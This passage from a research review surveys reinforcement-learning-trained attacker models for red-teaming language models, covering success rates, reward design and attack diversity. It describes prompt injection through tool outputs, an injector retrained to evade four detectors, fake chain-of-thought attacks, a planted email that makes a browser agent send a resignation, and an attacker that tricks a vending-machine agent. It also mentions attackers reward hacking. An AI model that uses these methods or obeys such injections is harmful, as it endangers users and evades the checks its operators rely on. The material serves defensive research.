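Jiang and colleagues compared WildTeaming with PAIR, a method in which a language model keeps revising an attack after seeing how the target responds. Against GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded on 79.9% of HarmBench goals and PAIR on 78.6%, so the human tactics made almost no difference to whether an attack succeeded at all. In these tests, they mainly added variety. To measure this, Jiang and colleagues calculated the share of goals on which each method found at least one, two, three, four and five distinct successes in 30 tries, then averaged the five shares.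 Against GPT-4, WildTeaming scored 60.1% and PAIR 44.9%. Against Vicuna 7B, a weaker open model, WildTeaming scored 88.1% and PAIR 59.5%, although PAIR was slightly better at finding a single success.

The security company Gray Swan sells a similar product, an automated testing tool called Shade, and runs public competitions in which people attack AI systems for prizes. According to its sales page, *Find Your AI Vulnerabilities Before an Attack*, Shade draws on attack patterns from more than 1.8 million competition attempts and automatically adds new ones as people discover them. The company says customers see new attacks weeks before they reach public databases. It does not explain how it turns attempts into patterns or whether it trains a model on them, and the page gives no measurements. If the claims are accurate, Shade's main advantage over a fixed collection is that its human material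 stays current.

### How quickly human attacks age

Transcripts may start losing value as soon as they are recorded, so keeping them current could matter a great deal. Derczynski and colleagues quote a 2023 interview study in which attackers described prompts as fragile, because either the goal or the model is always new and "the models are constantly updated".

Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that general updates may not be enough to make tactics obsolete. They built a test set of 2,000 harmful prompts from their collected tactics and sent it to several versions of the same models. The share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-4 was:

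| GPT-4 version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 36.0% |
| November 2023 | 38.6% |
| January 2024 | 29.4% |
| April 2024 | 37.4% |

The rate did not decline steadily over these ten months. Against three versions of the older GPT-3.5, it went from 46.8% to 43.9% and then up to 61.2%. These models are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the same prompts would work against a model released in 2026.

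Training a target on the tactics themselves had a far larger effect. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 2 7B, on several mixtures of data. Their test attacks succeeded 60.4% of the time after training on a general mixture that included some refusals, but only 1.7% of the time after training on a mixture that included 200,000 examples from their own dataset, which covers both harmful and harmless requests. The test attacks were new to the model but came from the same process as the training examples, so the test favoured the defence.

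Older human material gave much less protection against the same attacks. When Jiang and colleagues added public safety data, including Anthropic's transcripts, to a training mixture without refusals, the success rate fell only from 71.0% to 67.7%. The added data also included some well-known jailbreak templates, and the success rate of attacks using those templates fell from 66.0% to 27.3%, so the model had mostly learned to resist what it had seen. OpenAI described the same problem in 2026, writing that datasets of attacks from human red-teamers, prompted models and real users are small, so a model quickly overfits to their patterns and stays vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

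If an attacker learns from public transcripts, the target's developer can train against the same transcripts. The attacker may then spend much of its time repeating attacks that the target has already been trained to resist. Private transcripts should stay useful longer, at least until the developer learns what is in them. Broad tactics should also stay useful longer than exact wording, since an attacker can apply them in ways the target was not trained on.

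### From textbook to warm-up

Reinforcement learning has reduced how much attacker models need to learn from examples. Garak's attacker learns to attack entirely from transcripts, but more recent systems often use examples to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, during which it finds most of the effective attacks itself.

Jailbreak-R1 uses about 2,000 examples based on jailbreak prompts from WildTeaming. It discards very long prompts and those that no longer match their goal, then groups the rest by similarity to pick a varied set. It shows each selected prompt to Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, and asks the model to write the reasoning and an attack for a different goal. The tactics therefore come from people, but Qwen writes the final wording. Because Qwen is also the model being trained, the examples stay close to text it would already produce.

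The developers also trained a version without the warm-up. They tested both on HarmBench goals against eight target models:

| Attacker | Average success rate | Average diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| With warm-up | 65.19% | 0.975 |
| Without warm-up | 55.87% | 0.864 |

A higher diversity score means the attacks differ more in wording and meaning. The warm-up added 16.5 points against both Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 8B, but the version without it did two points better against Vicuna. The version without the warm-up also needed slightly fewer tries on average, 1.72 compared with 2.05. An ordinary model that had never seen an example attack still reached more than four-fifths of the success rate of one that had seen 2,000.

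DialTree's warm-up uses conversations written by a model instead of by humans. In *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) had an open model, Zephyr 7B, play both attacker and target. They collected 397 of the resulting dialogues, about 1% of the number of attacks in Anthropic's dataset. Their attacker started as Llama 3.1 8B, which its developer had trained to refuse harmful requests. Without the dialogues, it often refused to write attacks, so reinforcement learning had few to learn from. Training on the dialogues made it willing to attack and taught it to write a plan followed by a message in the required format.

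Copying examples during the warm-up did not make the attacker strong. With one conversation of up to five turns per goal, it succeeded on an average of 29.6% of HarmBench goals against six closed models after the warm-up alone, and on 82.7% after reinforcement learning. Success varied widely by target. The warmed-up attacker succeeded on 53.5% of goals against GPT-4.1 mini but only 1.5% against Claude 4 Sonnet, the hardest target. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate against Claude 4 Sonnet to 71%.

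After reinforcement learning, DialTree's attacker used several strategies that its developers did not find in the 397 examples, including false pretexts and gradual escalation. Human attackers already knew both, and Scale's list of tactics from the year before includes misleading context and harmless-looking steps that build up to a harmful request. The attacker may have rediscovered these strategies through practice, or it may have drawn on human writing in Llama's original training data, which can teach a model about persuasion even if it contains no red-team transcripts.

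Jailbreak-R1's second version and RL-Hammer, Wen and colleagues' attacker for prompt injection, both learned to attack without a warm-up, even though they started from models trained to refuse. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) also reports that safety training did not stop a model from becoming an effective attacker, including on goals absent from its training. Whether refusals are a serious obstacle probably depends on the starting model, the goals and how the developer words the task. For example, a model may be less likely to refuse a request to insert an instruction into a web page than a request for help with a bioweapon.

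OpenAI's GPT-Red starts as a strong reasoning model and learns through self-play. Its developers gave it a tool for testing and editing an attack before submitting a final version, an approach borrowed from human red-teamers. When OpenAI tested a different attacker model, revising attacks this way succeeded on more goals than making the same number of independent attempts. This kind of practice supplies some of what transcripts leave out, because the attacker produces its own failed attempts and learns about its current target.

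No published experiment appears to directly compare human-written with synthetic warm-up examples. The closest is Jailbreak-R1's comparison of training with and without a warm-up, but its warm-up examples combine human tactics with a model's wording. DialTree's results separate the warm-up's contribution from that of later training, but they do not show whether 397 human conversations would have worked better than Zephyr's.

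A fair comparison of human and synthetic examples would first train copies of one model on the same number of examples, with some copies learning from skilled people and others from another model. Every copy would then get the same reinforcement learning. The experiment would need to test the copies on targets newer than either set of examples and measure the variety of their attacks as well as their success. Synthetic examples can probably overcome refusals and teach a format as well as human ones. Any advantage of human examples is more likely to appear in the range of attacks the model tries at the start, since reinforcement learning can strengthen only attacks that the model tries.

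## How reinforcement learning finds attacks that no transcript contains

Reinforcement learning can find an attack that the starting model would almost never write, if the model can get there in steps. Suppose an attack needs three features, and the attacker includes each one, independently, in 1 attempt out of 100. All three will appear together about once in a million attempts. But if the first feature alone raises the judge's score, training soon makes it common. The second then appears after another hundred or so attempts, and the third after a hundred more. If an attack with only one or two of the features gets no reward, the attacker has to produce all three at once by chance.

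Designers of attackers have therefore put much of their effort into rewarding or informing the attacker before it fully succeeds.

### A classifier as the first reward

In 2022, Perez and colleagues wanted to find failures without asking people to write the attacks. They still used human attacks to train the judge, a small classifier, on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, in which paid people try to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. The classifier learned from these attacks what a failure looks like, but the attacker model had to learn what causes one without them.

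The attacker saw only a fixed one-line prompt. It had no particular goal and never read the target's replies. Its reward was

$$R = -\log(1 - p)$$

where *p* is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is offensive. The reward is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, 2.30 when it is 0.9 and 4.61 when it is 0.99, so a borderline reply earns something and a clear failure earns much more. Any output without a question mark scored −3, which kept the attacker writing questions.

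Perez and colleagues compared the attacker's questions with 2,598 opening questions that people had written for the same dataset. With a fairly strong KL penalty, the attacker's questions were about as varied as the human ones and about as likely to draw an offensive reply. The attacker succeeded more often with a weaker penalty, but mostly by asking about being invisible.

About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from the attackers trained by reinforcement learning. A larger share of the failures these attackers found came from questions that looked innocent, which suggests that people had not fully explored this kind of attack. However, the target was an early chatbot with little protection, and later attackers faced much harder targets.

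### When almost every attempt fails

Perez and colleagues' attacker drew some offensive replies before training, so it had successes to learn from at the start. Wen and colleagues' prompt-injection attacker, RL-Hammer, had few, if any. The untrained version, a small Llama model, succeeded on at most 3% of goals against the leading commercial models they tested.

RL-Hammer's only input is the instruction it has to get the target to follow, such as a request to unlock the user's front door. It rewrites the instruction, and a program inserts the result into the output of a tool the target is using. The program then checks whether the target took the intended action with the right details. The basic reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

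Ordinary GRPO raised this attacker's success rate to about 60% against another copy of Llama. Against commercial or specially defended models the rate stayed near zero, because in most groups every attempt failed and so all the advantages were zero. Training on the easy target first didn't help, because the attacker became so specialised that it still got almost no reward when training moved on to GPT-4o.

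Wen and colleagues noticed, however, that partway through training on the easy model, the attacker occasionally wrote something that also worked on a hard one. They therefore trained against both from the start, with this score:

| Result of the attack | Score |
|---|---|
| Succeeds on both targets | 1 |
| Succeeds only on the hard target | α |
| Succeeds only on the easy target | 1 − α |
| Fails on both | 0 |

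If α is 0.5, the score is the share of targets beaten. In a group of eight attacks where one beats both targets, two beat only the easy one and five fail, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.354. The advantage is +2.12 for the attack that beats both, +0.71 for each partial success and −0.71 for each failure. The attacker keeps learning from the easy target, and an attack that also works on the hard one gets three times the weight. When Wen and colleagues removed the partial credit, training was much slower and produced a weaker attacker.

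They also dropped the KL penalty, which Perez and colleagues had needed. Even a small penalty (β = 0.01) made the attacker noticeably weaker. Without it, the attacks mostly stayed readable, probably because the attacker started as a model that writes ordinary prose. Some outputs became extremely long or repetitive, so Wen and colleagues required the attack to sit between special markers and gave no reward to attacks that broke this rule, even if they succeeded.

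This took many attempts. A run with 310 training goals, eight attacks per goal and 40 passes through the goals produces about 99,000 attacks, each of which goes to every target.

The table gives the share of 100 new goals on which the trained attackers succeeded. Each row is a separate attacker, named for the hard model it trained against. The GPT-5 attacker also trained against GPT-5 mini.

| Trained against | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet |
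|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 1% | 56% | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 72% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 92% | 10% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 0% | 8% | 83% | 36% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 0% | 24% | 8% | 77% |

Every attacker did best against its own training target, and only the one trained against GPT-5 had any real success against that model. Much of what RL-Hammer learns is evidently specific to its target, and transcripts convey that kind of knowledge least well. All five targets date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

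These tests were also easier for the attacker because the target had only two tools, the one its user needed and the one the attacker wanted it to use. On AgentDojo, a more realistic benchmark with many tools, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o. That rate is higher than it looks, because GPT-4o carried out only 63% of the same instructions when Wen and colleagues gave them openly, as its user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 26% of the instructions when attacked and 40% when given them openly.

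The same method can train attackers for other aims that a program or model can score. At first, one of four detectors, a language model, caught 85% of RL-Hammer's injections. Wen and colleagues then added a reward for evading that detector. The retrained attacker evaded all four detectors and still succeeded on 97% of goals against its target.

RL-Hammer also produced jailbreaks, succeeding on 99% of goals against GPT-4o. Jailbreak-R1, whose warm-up used human tactics, succeeded on 10% with one attempt and 47% with ten. This is evidence that an attacker can succeed without human examples. It doesn't show how much such examples help, because the two systems differ in many other ways, probably including how much practice they had against GPT-4o.

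### A score for every message

The RL-Hammer attacker writes one injection and isn't shown the result. AdvGRPO, which Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in June 2026, trains attackers to hold a conversation. The attacker is given the conversation so far, its goal, and a description of the strategy to follow. Training starts with single messages, then moves on to conversations of up to five turns.

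GPT-4.1 was the target in training and also judged both the replies and the attacker's messages. Attackers that reason before they write get a third score for their reasoning. Bullwinkel and colleagues added it because such models often recognised that the task was adversarial and held back, or reasoned at length without focus. The score started near zero and began to rise after about ten training steps.

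An invented group of four attacks, from early in training when almost every reply is a refusal, shows why the reply and message scores need separate normalization:

| Attack | Reply score | Message score | Raw total | Total after separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.73 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.42 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.58 |

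Only attack A had any effect on the target, but its raw total is below the group's mean of 0.525, so ordinary GRPO would make the attack less likely. AdvGRPO instead subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation before adding the columns, which have equal weights in this example. Attack A then has the highest total. Finally, AdvGRPO rescales the totals across all the goals in the batch.

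Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the attackers on goals kept out of training, with a different model as judge. Some came from AdvBench, the collection that also supplied the training goals, and the rest from HarmBench. The rates are shares of goals on which GPT-4.1 gave a harmful answer:

| Attacker | AdvBench before training | AdvBench after | HarmBench before training | HarmBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
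| Qwen2.5 7B, one message | 15.8% | 72.5% | 29.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, up to five | 27.5% | 90.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning, one message | 0% | 79.1% | 0.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, one message | 23.3% | 79.1% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, up to five | 59.1% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 91.0% |

The reasoning model went from almost nothing to more than 70% without any example attacks to copy. Successful replies were so rare at first that its early progress must have come largely from the scores for its messages and reasoning.

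The results also show that removing a model's refusals doesn't automatically make it a good attacker. A version of Qwen2.5 14B without its safety training succeeded on 55.0% of HarmBench goals over several messages, five points below the ordinary version with the same instructions and 36 points below the trained attacker. An uncensored GPT-4o succeeded on 11.5%, or 35.5% when it used an established method of gradual escalation. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that they tried mostly small models, and that a much stronger uncensored model might work out good tactics on its own.

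AdvGRPO's attacks transferred to new targets better than most of RL-Hammer's. The 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 82% to 93% of goals against three models it was not trained against, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. These models are small, so an attacker that can beat GPT-4.1 might be expected to beat them too. The comparison with SEMA, an earlier method that writes all its messages in advance, is more informative. On AdvBench goals, which both methods trained on, SEMA did slightly better against two of the three new targets. On HarmBench goals, AdvGRPO led by 9 to 10.5 points against all three, so reading the target's replies seems to help most when the goal is unfamiliar.

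Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that AdvGRPO's attacks lose variety during training. The researchers built in checks to prevent reward hacking by the attacker model.

### Goals in plain language

AdvBench and HarmBench consist mainly of requests that a model should refuse. A developer may also worry about other kinds of failure, such as code that loads a nonexistent software package, which a criminal could then create and fill with malware. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, by researchers at NVIDIA, describes an attacker that can be given any such failure as a goal, described in ordinary English.

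A large model first expands the description into specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise the request and a marking scheme for deciding whether an attack has achieved the goal. The attacker, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, receives the goal with one example and one disguise, and writes a single attack. A judge applies the marking scheme to the target's reply. The attacker's reward is 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for an output in the wrong format.

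Training covered 15 goals, most of them about speech, including insults, threats and profanity. The researchers held back six others, all involving code or control characters, such as writing malware or naming packages that don't exist. The attacker's average success rate rose from 34% to 85% on new prompts for the 15 training goals, and from 21% to 29% on the six held-back goals. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 38% on the held-back goals, but it didn't score best in the tests used to choose between versions.

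The attacker therefore learned something general, though much less than it learned about its training goals. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers scored the two sets of goals differently. A language model judged the training goals, while garak's detectors, mostly programs that look for fixed patterns, judged the unfamiliar ones. On some unfamiliar goals, both the trained and the untrained attacker scored zero because the large model had changed the goal so much while expanding it that the detector no longer matched it. On some of the others, success peaked early and then fell, probably because the attacker was overfitting to its training goals.

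### A simulator inside each attempt

The attackers above learn from a score they receive after writing an attack or a message. OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, can also test an injection before submitting it. OpenAI explained in December 2025 that the attacker proposes an injection while it is still reasoning and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again, sometimes several times, before it submits a final version.

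The target's reasoning gives the attacker far more information than a pass or a fail. Suppose an agent reads a malicious email, considers obeying it and then decides that the request looks suspicious. The attack scores 0, just as it would if the agent had never noticed the email. The reasoning shows which of these happened, and it may also show what raised the suspicion.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says earlier automated attackers mostly got agents to fail in simpler ways, such as producing a particular phrase or taking a single unintended action. OpenAI has not published success rates for the Atlas attacker.

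### Self-play against many defenders

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, keeps the rehearsals and adds opponents that improve during training. It began as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. One round of self-play goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, such as searching the web or fixing some code, and one model from a group of defenders.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly have put text, and gives GPT-Red a malicious goal that suits the task.
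3. GPT-Red tests and revises an attack on the defender. Only the final version counts.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack obeys the rules of the scenario. An attack that breaks them earns nothing.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the malicious goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for finishing what its user asked.
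6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Each scenario fixes what GPT-Red controls. Usually it can change one tool result, such as an email or a web page, or a few unimportant files, but not the user's instructions to the agent. It generally sees the user's latest message and the original text where its attack will go. It gets a limited number of trial runs. After a trial, GPT-Red sometimes sees everything the defender did, and often the probability the defender assigned to each token it wrote. Those probabilities could show that a failed attack was getting closer to success.

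The definition of success also depends on the scenario. For injections, which are run in a simulation, the goal might be to send out private data or delete a folder. For jailbreaks, a judge measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer, so partial success earns partial reward.

As the defender improves, the attacker faces gradually harder problems. In OpenAI's smaller experiments, the attacker found a strategy that worked, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker's success rate dipped until it found another. The attacker tried simple overrides of the target's instructions early on and developed more elaborate attacks only later. Late versions of the attacker were better than early ones against nearly every saved version of the defender. Attackers trained against a fixed defender were good mainly against that defender, as RL-Hammer's results would suggest.

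OpenAI uses many defenders because an attacker facing only one often settled on a narrow kind of attack. In an early run against nine fixed models, the attacks GPT-Red found for one model did not always work on the other eight, so the attacker had apparently learned to look for each model's own weakness.

Two tests suggest that the skill carries over to unfamiliar settings. The first gave GPT-Red ten data-theft tasks that it had not trained on, against a coding agent. GPT-5.5, given the same tasks and tools, did about as well on the easier ones, but GPT-Red also solved harder ones that GPT-5.5 did not. Since GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, the difference is a fair measure of what attack training added, at least on this small set.

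The second test was against Vendy, a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of Vendy and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

### How much these attackers invent

An attack can be missing from an attacker model's training examples and still be well known to people. RL-Hammer used no examples, yet one run settled on polite wording and another on a commanding tone, both tactics familiar to con artists. GPT-Red fooled Vendy by posing as an administrator. All these attackers, like DialTree's, may have drawn on human writing in their original training data. Some also get ideas from their instructions, which give AdvGRPO's attackers a strategy to follow and NVIDIA's attacker a disguise.

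OpenAI makes a stronger claim about the Atlas attacker. It says the attacker used strategies that appeared in neither its human red-teaming campaign nor external reports. This may well be true, but outsiders will find it hard to assess because OpenAI has not listed the strategies or said how many people took part in the campaign and for how long. If the campaign was short, the human testers would have left many strategies untried.

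Outsiders can partly check the case of GPT-Red. OpenAI says an early version found a "novel class" of attack, the fake chain of thought, in which untrusted text imitates the target's own reasoning. It worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, the team told MIT Technology Review they had never seen this kind of attack.

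People had found it too. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the same basic attack, which succeeded on about 60% of harmful requests across six OpenAI models that had resisted nearly all standard jailbreaks. By their own account, quoted in jmason.ie's *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye and Cui developed it in late 2025 for a red-teaming contest run by OpenAI, and won. Another prize-winner, ndurner, recalls in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that they presented it at a symposium hosted by an OpenAI researcher.

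Kuo and colleagues used a related idea even earlier, in a 2025 attack that feeds altered reasoning back to a model. The attack cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2% on several reasoning models, according to a section added to the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) after it first appeared.

OpenAI is more careful in its technical paper than in its announcement. It says in a footnote that the attack was "independently novel" when GPT-Red discovered it and that Ye and colleagues found it at about the same time. OpenAI doesn't give the date of GPT-Red's discovery, so outsiders can't tell which came first. The contest shows at least that the company had access to a human version of the attack, even if the GPT-Red team didn't know of it.

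Independent rediscovery would still be impressive. The contest drew more than 600 entries and this one won a prize, so not every competent attacker would have thought of it. Developers also care whether an attack works on the current model, regardless of who thought of it first.

In OpenAI's smaller experiments, fake reasoning appeared only late in training, after the defender had learned to resist simpler attacks. This gives some support to the idea that the attacker discovered the tactic through practice. If it had already learned that the tactic worked before this training, it would probably have used it sooner. But the starting model might also have learned the tactic from its original training data and used it so rarely that it took many rounds of reinforcement to become common.

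Researchers could separate these explanations by taking a model whose training data ends before a particular attack was published, training it against a target known to be vulnerable to it, and checking whether the model finds the attack. None of the projects above reports such a test. There is strong evidence that reinforcement learning finds attacks missing from an attacker's examples, but without this test, the evidence that it finds attacks no person has thought of is mainly OpenAI's own claim.

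## Why trained attackers come to repeat themselves

When an attack succeeds, training makes the attacker more likely to write it again. The attacker then writes it more often, and each new success raises its probability further. This loop can turn a rare discovery into a reliable attack. It also makes other attacks less likely, including ones that work, because the probabilities of everything the attacker might write must add up to 1.

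Perez and colleagues saw an early case of this in 2022. They tried three strengths of KL penalty, and with the weakest, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible". (That penalty was 0.3 on their scale, which isn't comparable with Tava's 0.005.) The attacker had learned a kind of question that worked, and its reward didn't favour trying others.

### How a small lead grows

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the loop mathematically. They treat the model as choosing among whole outcomes, such as complete attacks, and training as a smooth climb towards higher expected reward. For any two outcomes *i* and *j*,

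$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here *p* is an outcome's current probability and *a* is its advantage, which in this version is its reward minus the average reward. The equation multiplies each advantage by a probability, so the more common of two equally good attacks pulls further ahead because training strengthens it more often.

Suppose an attacker writes attack A in 10% of its attempts and attack B in 5%. Both always work, and everything else fails. Solving the equation, with all the failures treated as one outcome, gives these shares as training proceeds:

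| All successes | Attack A | Attack B | A's written for each B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 5% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 38% | 12% | 3.2 |
| 90% | 79% | 11% | 7.3 |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 21.5 |

B's share more than doubles at first, then falls below where it started, even though B never stopped working. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the speed of this process but not its path. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but in this example it becomes very slow near the end because a success gets almost no advantage once nearly every attempt succeeds.

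Expected reward does not depend on variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that a model that repeats one working output gets the same pass-or-fail score as a model that spreads its attempts over all of them. Adding a KL penalty favors one mix of attacks over the others. In theory, if the penalty is small, the best attacker keeps the working attacks in almost the same proportions as the starting model, so if that model produced attack A twice as often as attack B, the trained attacker would still produce A about twice as often.

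But the penalty only weakly favours a mixture over repetition. If a success is worth 1 and the penalty's weight is 0.005, an attacker that writes only A scores about 0.002 less than the ideal mixture. A mixed attacker that fails 0.3% of the time therefore scores lower than one that repeats A and never fails. Dymetman argues that real models usually can't reproduce the ideal mixture exactly, so a weak penalty pushes them towards a few reliable outputs.

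A stronger penalty also has a drawback. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity keeps falling without a penalty, and that adding one preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. Developers of attacker models face the same tradeoff, which is why Wen and colleagues omitted the penalty.

### Three runs that narrowed

Bullwinkel and colleagues reported in June 2026 that their attackers tended to settle on a narrow set of framings. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tried to reproduce this with openly available models and a measure of variety chosen in advance.

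Tava trained the 14-billion-parameter attacker described earlier alongside a defender, Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini model. After every second round of attacker training, the defender was trained to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answers it had given to recent attacks. The attacker's prompt contained no suggested strategies, and the attacker was rewarded only for success.

To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 goals kept out of training. An encoder, a model that represents a text as a list of numbers, processed each attack. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, and the cosine distance between two lists measures how far apart they point. Attack diversity retention compares these distances with those of the untrained attacker:

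$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_{b} d_b(u)}{\sum_{b} d_b(0)}$$

*d_b(u)* is the mean distance between all pairs of valid attacks on goal *b* after *u* rounds, and *d_b(0)* is the same figure before training. A retention of 1 means the attacks on each goal are as spread out as at the start. In one set of samples from the second run, the mean distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, a retention of 0.60.

Tava ran the whole procedure three times. The success rates below are the share of goals on which the attacker's first attempt beat the original, untrained defender:

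| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 8 rounds | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Retention after 16 rounds | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Retention after 24 rounds | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success after 24 rounds | 85% | 58% | 77% |

Success rates rose by 58 to 81 percentage points while the attacks lost more than a third of their spread. The attacks became more varied at first, with retention reaching 1.41 after one round in the first run and 1.66 after two rounds in the second. In the first three rounds of each run, only 40 to 82 of the 1,536 attacks succeeded, so training had few successes to concentrate on. Training may have moved the attacker away from its usual failed attacks before it settled on a replacement.

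The kinds of attack that succeeded also changed. A program matched each successful attack to the closest of seven strategy descriptions. In the first three rounds, 53% of successful attacks were requests for the content in another form, such as a list or a translation, and 14% were requests presented as fiction or a hypothetical. In the last three rounds, requests for another form fell to 16%, and fictional or hypothetical requests rose to 63%.

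Not every run ended with one dominant strategy. In the final round, fiction and hypotheticals made up 79% of the successes in the first run but only 32% in the third, where three other strategies each made up at least 17%. Near-duplicates rose from under 5% of the sample to between 13% and 21%, so the attacker still was not mostly copying itself word for word.

Retention counts failed attacks as well as successful ones, so it probably overstates the loss of useful variety. If an untrained attacker fails almost every time, dropping some of those failed attacks removes little that was useful. However, a rough calculation from Tava's figures suggests that the successful attacks also became about a quarter to a third less varied.

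The three runs agree closely, but they all used the same 26 goals. Tava also decided to end training, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that retention had fallen well below the study's threshold of 0.75, which makes the stated uncertainty somewhat too small. Because every run used the same training scheme, the study could not show what caused the narrowing.

### Six possible causes

Tava's second study, also from November 2026, looked for the cause. It reanalysed the records of those three runs and added three new runs of 24 rounds each. One repeated the co-training, one froze the defender, and one repeated the co-training with the attacker's learning rate halved, so that each update changed the attacker less.

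| Possible cause of narrowing | What Tava found |
|---|---|
| The defender adapts, leaving fewer attacks that work | The attacker narrowed even sooner against a frozen defender |
| Some kinds of attack simply succeed more often | Attacks resembling earlier winners succeeded 10 to 15 points more often in every new run |
| The reward makes successful attacks more common | Successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general in all 72 rounds of the earlier runs |
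| Each update uses at most 512 attacks, which might distort the mix | The attacks used were about as varied as the full set |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a corner | The half-rate run narrowed to 0.705 with only small updates |
| The measure picks up something other than strategy | Longer attacks account for part of the fall |

At round 12, retention was 0.496 against the frozen defender and 0.891 in co-training. By round 24, the figures were 0.519 and 0.552. Defender updates therefore seem to delay narrowing without preventing it. A plausible reason for the delay is that when the defender learns to resist the attacker's most frequent attack, other attacks get another chance to succeed.

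Chance may explain some of the gap at round 12. The two runs had identical settings for the first two rounds, yet their retention differed by 0.16 after the second. The frozen run also began with two unusually large updates, which could have given it a head start. Still, the four runs with an adapting defender averaged 0.763 at round 12, and the frozen run's 0.496 is far outside their usual range.

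Resembling a previously successful attack gave a steadier advantage. Tava matched each new attack to the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous round. If the earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was more likely to succeed too, whether or not the defender had just been updated. Successful patterns therefore lasted long enough for training to keep strengthening them.

In the last four rounds of co-training, 83% to 88% of attacks began with the same four words, up from 7% to 16% in rounds 7 to 11. Over the last six rounds, attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for other attacks.

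GRPO scores each attack against its group's average, so training can make a style rarer even if it works half the time. If 85% of attacks use the favourite opening, average success is 60.5% and the standard deviation is 0.489. The other attacks succeed 52% of the time, so their average advantage is (0.52 − 0.605)/0.489 = −0.17, and training makes them rarer. Tava recorded values between −0.12 and −0.18 in rounds 17 to 21. Earlier in training, when average success might be 30%, the same 52% success rate would have given them an advantage of +0.48.

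Tava concludes that narrowing probably begins between the judge's score and the attacker's next attacks, because rewarding only success amplifies whatever already works best. The study supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Each new condition had only one run and one random seed, one classifier judged every attack, and one encoder measured the distances. Most importantly, no run changed the reward, which would have tested the explanation directly.

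Some of the evidence also fits this explanation poorly. If the reward amplifies whatever wins, a strategy that is unusually common among one round's winners should be more common in the next round. The correlation was between −0.01 and 0.15 in the three earlier runs, and between 0.30 and 0.65 in the new ones. The seven strategy labels may be too broad to show the pattern reliably. It is also unclear why some attacks do better. The defender may be weak against them, or the judge may be too ready to call the replies harmful.

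Even so, the general explanation has support beyond Tava's experiments. Sinha and colleagues' equation predicts narrowing, and Bullwinkel and colleagues observed it in attackers that were rewarded for coherent messages that followed an assigned strategy, as well as for success. Collapse can therefore occur even when success isn't the only thing rewarded. A reward that gives no credit for variety may be enough to cause it. Methods that only encouraged less predictable wording did little to help.

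### Different words, same attack

A pupil who wants a homework tutor to give away an answer could ask for a story in which a teacher, a detective or a talking dog reads out the answer. All three requests use the same tactic, and a tutor that learned to recognise it could refuse them all. But the requests might share few words, so a measure based on wording would count them as varied.

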